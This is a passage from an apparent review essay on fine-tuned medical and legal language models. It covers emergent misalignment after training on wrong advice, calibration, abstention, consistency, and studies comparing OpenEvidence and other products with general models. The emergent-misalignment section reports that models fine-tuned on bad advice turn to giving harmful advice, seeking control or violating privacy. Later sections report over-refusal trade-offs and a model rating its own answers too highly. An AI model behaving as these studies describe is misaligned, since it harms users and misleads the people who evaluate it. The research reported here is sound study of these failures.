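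Fewer refusals aren't always harmful. A doctor may need to know the fatal dose of a drug in order to treat an overdose, and a model that refuses to discuss it is less useful. Tests therefore need to include both legitimate questions that sound dangerous and requests that a model should refuse.

### Emergent misalignment from wrong advice

A model with weakened refusals gives harmful answers to people who ask for them. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad answer leads a model to behave badly on unrelated and often harmless questions. Researchers first saw this after training models to write insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

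*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the experiment to medicine and law. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health and law, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Some obviously wrong answers were absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers from any one field caused broad misalignment, to a similar degree whichever field they came from. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones, which is worrying because a reviewer is less likely to notice them.

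In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers asked three fine-tuned models 168 questions from outside the training topics, repeating each question eight times. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the model trained on risky financial advice and 27.3% for the one trained on reckless sports advice. Further training alone doesn't explain these rates. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same data don't produce comparable misalignment.

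The leading explanation is that the model learns a character as well as a set of answers. Its pre-training text contains many kinds of speakers, and fine-tuning can make thousands of bad answers more probable by shifting the model towards the kind of speaker who would give them. That speaker would also give bad answers on other subjects. When researchers fine-tune models on facts from a particular century, the models similarly reason as if they lived in it.

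Researchers can test this explanation by finding internal patterns associated with such a character and changing their strength. If it is right, strengthening a pattern should make a well-behaved model misbehave, and weakening it should improve a misaligned one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies this test to models fine-tuned on medical, legal and security data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* provides some evidence of a common cause across topics. Its finance and sports models had become more likely to produce the medical model's bad answers, although the set used to confirm this had only ten pairs of answers. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

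The effect is fairly easy to reverse. In the *Persona Features* study, further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. Stopping training early can also prevent the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so in most cases the researchers could stop in time and keep over 90% of the task performance. In the PaLM 2 experiment, the damage from learning unknown facts also came late in training.

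Studies differ on how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and it was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. Thomson's base model is in that group, though this doesn't mean Thomson is misaligned. By contrast, all four models tested in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) became misaligned after training on each of three bad-advice datasets, one of them medical.

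The training mixture may explain some of the difference. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat and the other half was bad medical, financial or sports advice. Only one of the six resulting models, a finance model, became clearly misaligned. The test had ten questions, so it could have missed a weak effect.

In the advice experiments, every answer about the chosen field was deliberately bad, whereas ordinary training data are mostly right and their errors are unintentional. If the explanation about characters is correct, a few errors among thousands of good answers suggest a competent adviser who sometimes makes mistakes. The experiments don't show that occasional wrong doses or missed deadlines would make a model generally malicious, and they don't establish what share of errors would be safe.

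The risk is greater when errors are systematic. If a developer uses training answers written by another model that regularly recommends an unsafe treatment, the data start to resemble the experimental sets, and the errors may be too subtle to notice in a quick review. The developer could save several versions of the model during training, test them on questions unrelated to medicine, and compare them with a model trained on a corrected sample of the same data.

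## Confidence, abstention and consistency

A test score is an average over many questions, but a patient or client relies on a single answer. How far to trust that answer depends on three properties that the average does not show. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Abstention means declining to answer, or asking for missing facts, when an answer would be unsafe. Consistency means giving the same answer when someone repeats the question or rewords it without changing its meaning.

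### Calibration

Researchers measure a model's confidence either from the probability it gives its chosen answer or by asking it to state a percentage. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 75 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. For a whole test, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin and take a weighted average, called the expected calibration error:

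$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. With only the 100 answers above, the error is 0.15. If the model also gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55 right, the gap for those answers is 0.05 and the overall error falls to 0.10.

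A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gave 65% confidence to each of 200 answers, 130 of them correct, would have a calibration error of zero, but a doctor couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

Supervised fine-tuning could easily make a model overconfident. The loss keeps falling as the model gives the training answer more probability, even when that answer is already the most probable. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from about 0.11 to 0.01. After many passes through the training set, the model may become almost as certain about new questions as about the training questions, without having better grounds for its answers.

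One matched comparison fits this account. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, UltraMedical was more overconfident than the general Llama model. In *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), by contrast, medical models were better calibrated overall than general ones, although the medical model Meditron-7B was overconfident in the middle of the range. But the general models plotted there, such as Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, are not the ones the medical models were built from.

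Other developers didn't compare their models' calibration with that of the base models. *Aletheia* (2026), for example, reports a calibration error of 0.275 for a medical version of Qwen2.5-3B, with the worst calibration on critical conditions, but compares the model with its base on accuracy, not calibration. Nobody seems to have published a matched calibration test for legal models.

Training for a narrow task can produce well-calibrated models. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), most of the small models that checked scan reports for inconsistencies had calibration errors of about 0.03, while Gemma and Llama had large gaps between confidence and accuracy. This yes-or-no task is much simpler than giving advice.

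A developer can also correct a model's confidence without changing its weights, by measuring how often the model is right at each level of confidence on questions with known answers. A stated 90% might then become 75%. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, two such methods cut the average calibration error of models with 7 to 8 billion weights from 0.243 to between 0.03 and 0.04 on multiple-choice questions. On a second measure of calibration, the error fell only to about 0.10. If a model is equally sure of its right and wrong answers, the correction can't show which are wrong.

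*Just how sure are you?* (2026) fine-tuned two image models, including MedGemma, to state their confidence better and found a trade-off between calibration and separating right answers from wrong ones. On the hardest questions, where the models were right about 20% of the time, no method based on stated confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones well.

### Choosing when to abstain

If a model's confidence is informative, a developer can have it answer only above some threshold. Suppose a model answers 40 questions with 95% confidence and gets 38 right, 30 with 80% confidence and gets 24 right, and 30 with 50% confidence and gets 15 right. These are the results of different thresholds:

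| Lowest confidence at which the model answers | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100 | 23 | 23% | 0 |
| 70% | 70 | 8 | 11% | 15 |
| 90% | 40 | 2 | 5% | 39 |

The strictest threshold prevents 21 wrong answers but withholds 39 right ones. A model that refused every question would never be wrong, but it would be useless. An error rate among answered questions therefore means little unless researchers also report how many questions the model answered, or how often it refused questions it could have answered correctly.

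Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, measured both kinds of mistake. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on pairs of better and worse replies to 1,918 questions about Australian law. Each question appeared twice:

1. With the passage that answers it, the better reply was the answer and the worse one was a fixed sentence saying that the context was insufficient.
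2. With a passage from an unrelated document, the two replies swapped places.

A model can't do well on both versions by becoming generally bolder or more cautious, so it has to learn to use the passage. Maniyar and colleagues tested it on 150 new questions:

| Passage in the prompt | Refusals before training | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| An unrelated one | 87.3% | 99.3% |

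Prompting had not made the original model refuse only when the passage was insufficient. When instructed to do so, it refused far too often. Without that instruction, it nearly always answered from the right passage, but it made up some answers when given the wrong one.

The improvement is large, but the test was easy, because the wrong passages came from random documents. A real search is more likely to return a near miss, such as a section of the right statute that covers deeds instead of ordinary contracts. Maniyar and colleagues tested the trained model with passages found by search, but they measured how closely its answers resembled the reference answers and did not report refusals. The two refusal rates for the right passage don't correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 150, so the researchers may have left some questions out.

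Harvey trained for a similar behaviour on a larger scale. Its Review Table runs the same questions on up to 10,000 documents, and some questions won't apply to every document. A question about when a tenant can end a lease, for instance, has no answer in an employment contract. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a version of GLM-5.2 that learned to abstain in such cases during reinforcement learning. The model beat the strongest rivals by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citation quality, at about a tenth of the cost. Harvey published no separate figures for abstention, so outsiders can't tell whether the model also leaves blanks when the document does contain an answer, which could lead a lawyer to wrongly conclude that a contract lacks a clause.

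### Questions that omit a decisive fact

A confidence threshold doesn't help much when the user has left out a fact that decides the answer. A model may be rightly confident that nitrofurantoin is a common treatment for urinary infections, but the drug is generally unsuitable for someone whose kidneys work poorly. If a supplier asks how long they have to sue but doesn't say which law governs the contract, the answer could be six years under English law or five under Scots law. In both cases the model should ask for the missing fact or explain how the answer depends on it.

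*LexPilot* (2026) examined Chinese laypeople's questions about civil cases. Three advanced general models explicitly told users that essential details were missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time, and they went straight to predicting the verdict 34.4% to 41.3% of the time. *DLawBench* (2026) tested models in longer consultations and found that they did worse when clients most needed guidance. The models also sometimes accepted a client's mistaken account and built their legal analysis on it.

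*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify the missing fact. It has 58 complete legal questions and 144 versions with something important removed, covering 24 US jurisdictions, with annotations by practising attorneys. The main score combines recall $R$, the share of the missing facts that the model names, with precision $P$, the share of the facts it names that really are missing and important:

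$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

This gives recall more weight, which makes sense if overlooking a decisive fact does more harm than asking an unnecessary question. A model that asked about everything would still score badly, getting only 0.36 with perfect recall and a precision of 0.1. None of the ten leading models tested scored above 0.46, and the median recall was 0.44. The models either hedged indiscriminately or made up assumptions without telling the user. None of them both recognised incomplete questions and answered complete ones directly.

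Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, scored the two kinds of mistake separately. Working with Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits and withheld critical facts from 56% of them. The correct answer to these incomplete questions was "inconclusive". Every system received the same statutes and official guidance.

| System | Complete cases right | Incomplete cases right |
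|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2, ordinary prompt | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, separate checking steps | 89% | 89% |

With the ordinary prompt, Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Detailed instructions to defer when a critical fact was missing made GPT 5.2 much better at recognising incomplete cases but too cautious on complete ones.

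Whether that is an improvement depends on how common incomplete cases are. In an office where only 10% of cases lacked a decisive fact, the instructions would lower GPT 5.2's overall accuracy from about 80% to 70%. The two prompts perform equally well when about 22% of cases are incomplete, if both kinds of mistake count equally. That percentage would probably be lower if a wrong decision did more harm than a delay.

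The system in the last row mostly avoids the trade-off. One step lists the facts the law requires, a second compares them with the case, and a third reviews the result. The system decides only if no critical fact is missing. When a single step combined all three tasks, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 75%. The method uses more computation but leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer should try something like it before concluding that a model needs fine-tuning to ask for missing facts.

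There is less evidence on whether fine-tuning itself helps. Thomson recognised missing facts somewhat more often than its base model, but Afane and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench*, which found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining and that larger models were no better. This could be a problem for the newer medical models, many of which learn to reason during their medical training. Prompting models to ask follow-up questions doesn't guarantee better answers either. In *MediQ*, which Afane and colleagues also cite, doing so lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11% compared with diagnosing immediately.

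### Consistency

A model can give conflicting answers to the same question, because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness. If its answer to the Scottish supplier is five years in 80% of runs and six years in the rest, two people who ask that question have a 32% chance of getting different answers. Rewording the question can add to the variation.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, gave models seven versions of each medical exam question. Besides the original, there were five with changes to the options or the task and one with no options at all. The results for three medical models and their bases, with the base model's score first, were:

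| Base and medical model | Average accuracy | Same answer in all seven versions | Right in all seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and Med42 | 55.1% → 58.0% | 17.3% → 19.2% | 8.9% → 12.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini and MediPhi | 57.1% → 54.9% | 20.0% → 15.8% | 14.8% → 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B | 48.6% → 52.1% | 9.2% → 6.2% | 6.3% → 3.3% |

MedGemma had higher average accuracy than Gemma, but the number of questions it got right in every version was only about half of Gemma's. Larger models were much more consistent. GPT-5-mini, a general model, gave the same answer to all seven versions of 62.8% of the questions and the correct answer to all seven versions of 58.0%. When its seven answers agreed, they were right about 92% of the time, compared with 84.4% on average. Agreement can therefore help a developer decide when a strong model should abstain. When the seven answers from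 a small model agreed, they were right between about half and three-quarters of the time, depending on which of the six models was tested.

These scores understate how consistent the models would be under harmless rewording alone, because one version asks for the three wrong options instead of the right one, and another replaces the right option with "None of the provided options". MedGemma got only 5.9% of the questions right in the second of these, so it couldn't have got more than 5.9% right in every one of the seven versions. Cocchieri and colleagues also gave the general models a short instruction such as "You are a medical expert", which may have helped those models slightly.

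Domingo-Aldama, De La Iglesia and colleagues (2026), in *To Adapt or not to Adapt*, found the same weakness in other medical models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with two medical versions, Aloe-Beta and their own Marmoka, using three prompts and three runs each. The table shows accuracy on MedQA and includes the Marmoka version that did best in English.

| Change to the question | Llama 3.1 | Aloe-Beta | Marmoka |
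|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 59.6% | 62.4% |
| Options in a different order | 61.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Extra option, "None of the others" | 56.1% | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Right answer replaced by "None of the others" | 27.5% | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Question and options reworded | 58.6% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

The medical models compared with Llama about as before when the options were reordered, but fell far behind it when the right answer was missing. Domingo-Aldama and colleagues suggest that Llama may simply choose "None of the others" more readily, which would also explain why its score fell most when that option was present but wrong. Even so, a medical model that rarely rejects all the options could be dangerous if a doctor asked it to choose among three unsuitable drugs.

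Medical training had a clearer benefit in Spanish. On a large set of Spanish exam questions, a version of Marmoka trained on Spanish text scored 63.3%, compared with 58.6% for Llama. Marmoka had a similar lead when the questions were reworded, but scored 5.5 points below Llama when the right answer was missing.

The rewording results need some caution because each model rewrote the questions before answering them. Aloe-Beta sometimes dropped clinical details or changed facts about the patient, which could change the right answer. The study also reports average accuracy for each kind of change, and a steady average can hide many individual answers that switched between right and wrong. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested consistency more directly by asking each question in two wordings with the same meaning and checking whether the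 answers agreed.

General models have similar weaknesses. Gu (2025) stress-tested several in *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, a preprint later published in *Nature Medicine* (June 2026). Small changes to a prompt could change the models' answers, and the models could often guess correctly without information they needed, such as a medical image. GPT-4o sometimes refused to answer when the image was missing, but adding an "Unknown" option did not reliably lead the models to abstain. Cocchieri and colleagues found that three general models typically chose the right option 40% to 50% of the time without seeing the question, compared with 25% for random guessing. Although Gu's paper appeared in the journal in 2026, the models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, so current general models may be considerably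 less fragile.

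## Specialist products and general models compared on the same questions

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are specialist products for doctors. Tests that compare products like these with general models help buyers decide whether the specialist products are worth having. These tests are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, because the companies don't publish which models they use or how they trained them.

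### The *Nature Medicine* study

In December 2025 Vishwanath and colleagues posted a preprint in which three general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on MedQA and HealthBench. Before *Nature Medicine* published the study on 12 June 2026, the researchers switched to newer general models and added a test with physicians. The test used 100 anonymised queries that clinicians at the hospital group NYU Langone had typed into its private version of GPT. Twelve US physicians, who didn't know which system wrote each answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians rating each answer. The researchers also included the AI summary that appears above Google's search results, since many clinicians come across it.

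The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The physicians' ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies.

| System | 500 MedQA questions | 500 HealthBench items (out of 100) | 100 real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
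| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI summary | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Claude answered only three more MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence, but the gap on HealthBench was much larger. On the real queries, the only statistically significant differences were between a general model and one of the three lowest-scoring systems, so the two products built for clinicians did about as well as a free search feature. The physicians' scores for the same answer often differed by a point, but all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two products overall.

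No system received significantly more flags for harmful content or hallucination than the others. This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because flags seem to have been rare and a test of 100 queries can easily miss a difference in rare events. Refusal rates differed more. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the queries, Google's summary refused 6%, and the others refused 1% to 3%.

OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The physicians' notes make this doubtful. The researchers sorted the notes on low-scoring answers and found 13 complaints that OpenEvidence was disorganised, but also 15 about incomplete clinical content and 12 about the omission of something critical to safety, which is a more serious fault than poor organisation. Each general model had two to four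 complaints about such omissions. Writing a note was optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards, so these counts are only suggestive.

### Objections that the physicians' ratings answer

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Some of its objections repeated those of the journal's reviewers, who had seen a first version of the paper that involved no physicians.

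One objection is that the general models may have been trained on the test questions, since MedQA and HealthBench are both public. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer (2026) in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that his company had chosen not to train on them. The objection is reasonable, but Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence had itself announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam the summer before. The objection doesn't apply to the NYU queries, which were never public.

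Another objection concerns the judges. In the first version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 alone graded answers to HealthBench, which OpenAI had created, and an OpenAI model came first. The researchers replaced it with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models they were testing. HealthBench can also penalise trivial faults. OpenEvidence gave an example, quoted by Kucharski, in which it scored 20% worse for leaving out a particular email header. The physicians' ratings avoid these problems. One reviewer asked for those ratings to be the primary evidence and HealthBench a supplement, and Vishwanath and colleagues agreed.

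### Objections that remain

Vishwanath and colleagues typed each question into the two products through a web browser, but sent questions to the general models through an API, a direct connection for software. A browser version may have hidden instructions or length limits. The researchers replied that the products offered no API and that clinicians have to use the browser version too. This is a fair defence of using the products' scores to measure what their users get, but a weaker defence of the comparison, since few doctors use GPT through an API. A reviewer suggested reformatting the answers to a common length and layout, which would have removed part of the difference, but the researchers declined because layout affects how useful an answer is in practice.

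That decision also makes it unclear how much the physicians rewarded good writing. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the MIT researcher quoted earlier, told Spichak that holistic ratings favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational. The physicians scored correctness separately from clarity, but a fluent answer may also seem more correct, and they had no reference answers to check against. The lack of a clinical reference standard was a main complaint of Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate.

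All 100 questions came from clinicians who had decided to ask a version of GPT, and people may ask a chatbot different questions than they would ask a medical reference tool. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, told Palmer that NYU physicians' questions tended to be short. The researchers released their rating scheme and some sample questions but not the full set, so outsiders can't check whether the selection favoured any product or model.

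This is also why the alleged conflict of interest is hard to dismiss or confirm. OpenEvidence claims that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power their own medical AI, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann told Spichak that the researchers stood by the study and had disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required. The physicians didn't know which system they were rating, so they couldn't have favoured one on purpose, but the choice of questions could still have been biased. OpenEvidence, which investors valued at $12 billion, also has a strong interest in the dispute.

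### A study with OpenEvidence's own questions

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to Palmer, and they released a preprint less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result from the *Nature Medicine* paper. It used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. A physician from the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, and chose the better one on each of five measures or called them equal.

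The main result is the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, which gives a difference of about 30 points. The table averages each system's results against the other three:

| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
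|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, however. They specified the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can examine this study more closely than the NYU one.

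The study's most obvious weakness is its sample of physicians. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised or preferred its style. Account holders favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy by 33.8 points, but physicians without accounts also favoured it, by 22.6 points, so familiarity explains only part of the lead.

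The ratings also seem to reflect the physicians' impressions more than any fact-checking. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which isn't long enough to read two answers and look up their claims. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on the quality of its sources, but in the main analysis the physicians saw no citation lists and could judge only the sources mentioned in the text of the answers. When Feng and colleagues counted only the cases where a physician found one answer "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

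GPT-5.5 did poorly partly because its answers were short. Physicians tended to favour longer answers, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. Length is a harder way to explain OpenEvidence's lead, because OpenEvidence was still 17.2 points ahead on accuracy when its answer was shorter.

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison on 187 HealthBench questions, which didn't come from OpenEvidence's users. OpenEvidence led again, by 14.1 points on accuracy. In the NYU study, it had trailed every general model on HealthBench by at least 14 points. The two studies used different HealthBench questions and mostly different model versions. They also graded answers differently. The NYU study used AI judges with checklists, while Feng and colleagues had physicians choose between two answers. The scores therefore aren't directly comparable, even though both studies used HealthBench.

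When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers, the models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, as the physicians had, so the reversal doesn't prove that AI judges simply favour general models. The models matched the physicians much less reliably on the remaining places. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers so highly that its rankings were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with the physicians'.

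### NOHARM

For a third comparison, *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases across ten specialties from written requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They made ten variants of each case, changing details that shouldn't affect the advice.

For each case, three physicians rated possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. They rated 4,249 actions across all cases. In a simplified example about an uncomplicated urinary infection, a good answer would recommend ordering a urine test, prescribing a standard antibiotic and telling the patient when to come back. Recommending opioids or a visit to an emergency department would count against it. An AI judge then checked which actions each answer recommended, and its verdicts matched physicians' verdicts about as closely as physicians' verdicts matched one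 another.

The overall score combines precision, the weighted share of recommended actions that were appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of appropriate actions that the answer included. Recall therefore accounts for omissions such as a missing warning, which many tests of hallucination ignore. Mild, moderate and severe consequences have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has one appropriate action whose omission could have severe consequences, two with moderate consequences and five with mild ones, for a total weight of 45. An answer that omits all five mild actions has a recall of 40/45, or 89%, while one that omits only the severe action has a recall of 21/45, or 47%.

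In the first version, from December 2025, a specialist system only narrowly beat the best general model, as a reviewer noted in the *Peer Review File*. The July 2026 version covers more systems and has a clearer result. According to Palmer, the products of OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the 20 models in the main comparison. The four products did not differ significantly from one another. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. A system that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

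Instructions probably account for part of the products' lead. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that asked for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the products got worse, presumably because the companies had already given their products suitable instructions. The products as a group still outscored the four best general models under every prompt. They also lost less accuracy when irrelevant details of a case changed. General models could narrow the gap if one model reviewed another's answer, but only when a strong model produced the final answer.

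These results may make specialist products as a group look better than they are, because each company decided whether to grant API access. Several granted it only after the researchers had published sample cases, and UpToDate's product is not included. The sample cases could also have helped companies prepare. To check for this, Wu and colleagues trained a model on the published cases. It did almost perfectly on those and much worse on the unpublished ones, but none of the tested systems showed such a gap.

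The judge also often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, which would favour a product designed to list every step. NOHARM therefore measures how safe it would be to follow an answer as if it were complete, while doctors normally add their own judgement. In a separate trial with 101 generalist physicians, those given GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but still scored below leading general models used alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made.

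### Why the three studies disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | A hospital's private GPT | OpenEvidence | Doctors' requests to specialists |
| Grading of the answers | Physicians rated each one separately | Specialists compared two at a time | AI judge with a list of rated actions |
| Access to the products | Browser | API | API |
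| Better overall | General models | OpenEvidence | Specialist products |

In the first two studies, physicians had originally chosen one kind of system for their questions, and that kind did better. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians use the two kinds of tool for different purposes. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as a drug dose, and takes tricky cases to a general model. But this division doesn't fit the NOHARM results well, because the NOHARM cases were difficult enough for doctors to consult a specialist, and the specialist products did better on them.

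How researchers access the specialist products may affect the results. The products did worse than the general models in the comparison that used a browser and better in the two that used an API. Wu and colleagues also tested several products by hand in a browser, and every product they tested both ways did worse there than through the API. They ran the two tests in different months, so an update could explain the difference. But if the browser versions are worse, the API results overstate how well these products work for ordinary users.

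NOHARM probably gives the best evidence of the three on unsafe omissions, because its questions came from neither side and experts rated the possible actions before anyone graded a system. The NYU ratings are better evidence of how a practising doctor would receive an answer to a short question. To find the cause of the disagreement, researchers could have the same physicians grade the NYU and OpenEvidence questions by both methods, accessing every system in the same way. They would need NYU's private questions.

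None of the three studies shows that fine-tuning caused a product's success or failure. Wu and colleagues describe all four of their products as retrieval systems. But the general models in the other two studies could also search the web, so retrieval alone doesn't distinguish the two groups. The quality of the document collection, the instructions and any private training could all affect the results.

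### Citations and newer products

Doctors may prefer a specialist product because they can check its sources, but NOHARM and the NYU study didn't evaluate those sources. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave for 150 prompts and found none that were confirmed as invented. That is a good result by the narrowest definition of hallucination, but the study didn't test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's statements, so the product's groundedness remains unknown. OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 references per answer, and few doctors would check them all.

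The companies have since published more favourable tests of their own. In September 2026 OpenEvidence introduced Darwin, a model that answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Three general models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%, so Darwin's lead was at most six questions. OpenEvidence reports that Darwin also led on three harder tests, including NOHARM. Only selected partners and researchers could use Darwin at launch, so its scores don't describe the product most doctors had.

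In October, Doximity reported that its tool for checking drug doses had outperformed general models, some of which made dangerous mistakes. In *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, Hughes (2026) describes this as the company's latest attempt to stand out from the large AI developers. A tool built to check doses may well be better at it than a chatbot, but an independent group should repeat the test before a hospital relies on the result.

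### Legal products

In law, the legal products had better sources than their general rivals in both the study by Magesh and colleagues and Thomson Reuters' test with attorney editors. A law firm choosing between complete products can reasonably count this as an advantage. But if the firm could connect a general model to the same databases, the legal product's lead might largely disappear, as Thomson Reuters' own test with shared content suggests.

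## When a model is dependable enough for advice

A hospital or law firm that has picked the best system on such tests still has to decide what to use it for. The same error rate can be fine for one use and far too high for another. It depends on who asks the question, who checks the answer, what an unnoticed mistake costs, and what the person would have done without the model. Three uses differ on all of these:

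| | Doctor checking a dose | Lawyer drafting a brief | Layperson with chest pain or an eviction notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could catch a mistake | The doctor or a pharmacist | The lawyer, the opponent or the judge | Often nobody |
| What checking takes | A minute with the drug's label | Hours of reading the cited cases | Knowledge the person usually lacks |
| What an unnoticed mistake can cost | An injury | The case, and a penalty for the lawyer | A life or a home |
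| What the person would otherwise do | Look up the dose | Research and write the brief unaided | Search the web, ask a friend or wait |

Doctors can check the model's answers most easily but have the least to gain from using it. Comparing an answer with the label takes about as long as reading the label, so the model saves time only if the doctor skips the check. Doctors also have to judge whether correct advice is worth following. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that OpenEvidence gives him better answers than general models do, but that following its every recommendation for every patient would be "crazy" and a huge waste of resources.

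A lawyer saves time with a model's draft even after checking everything, because reading 20 cases is faster than finding them and building an argument from them. A draft with a few gaps can therefore be useful, even if the all-pass rate for such drafts is low. But reading the cited cases won't reveal a good argument that the draft left out.

Telling a layperson with chest pain to rest can kill them if they are having a heart attack, which is far worse than taking up an afternoon and some of the hospital's time to check a strained muscle. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline may lose the chance to contest an eviction, but a tenant who would otherwise get no advice might still be better off with an imperfect model.

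A model can reasonably be considered dependable enough for a use if it leaves people no worse off than their usual alternative would, given how much they actually check its answers. Accuracy tests measure only part of this.

### Better models and less careful checking

Let $e$ be the share of a model's answers that are wrong and $c$ the share of those mistakes that a checker catches. The share of answers with an undetected mistake is

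$$u = e\,(1-c)$$

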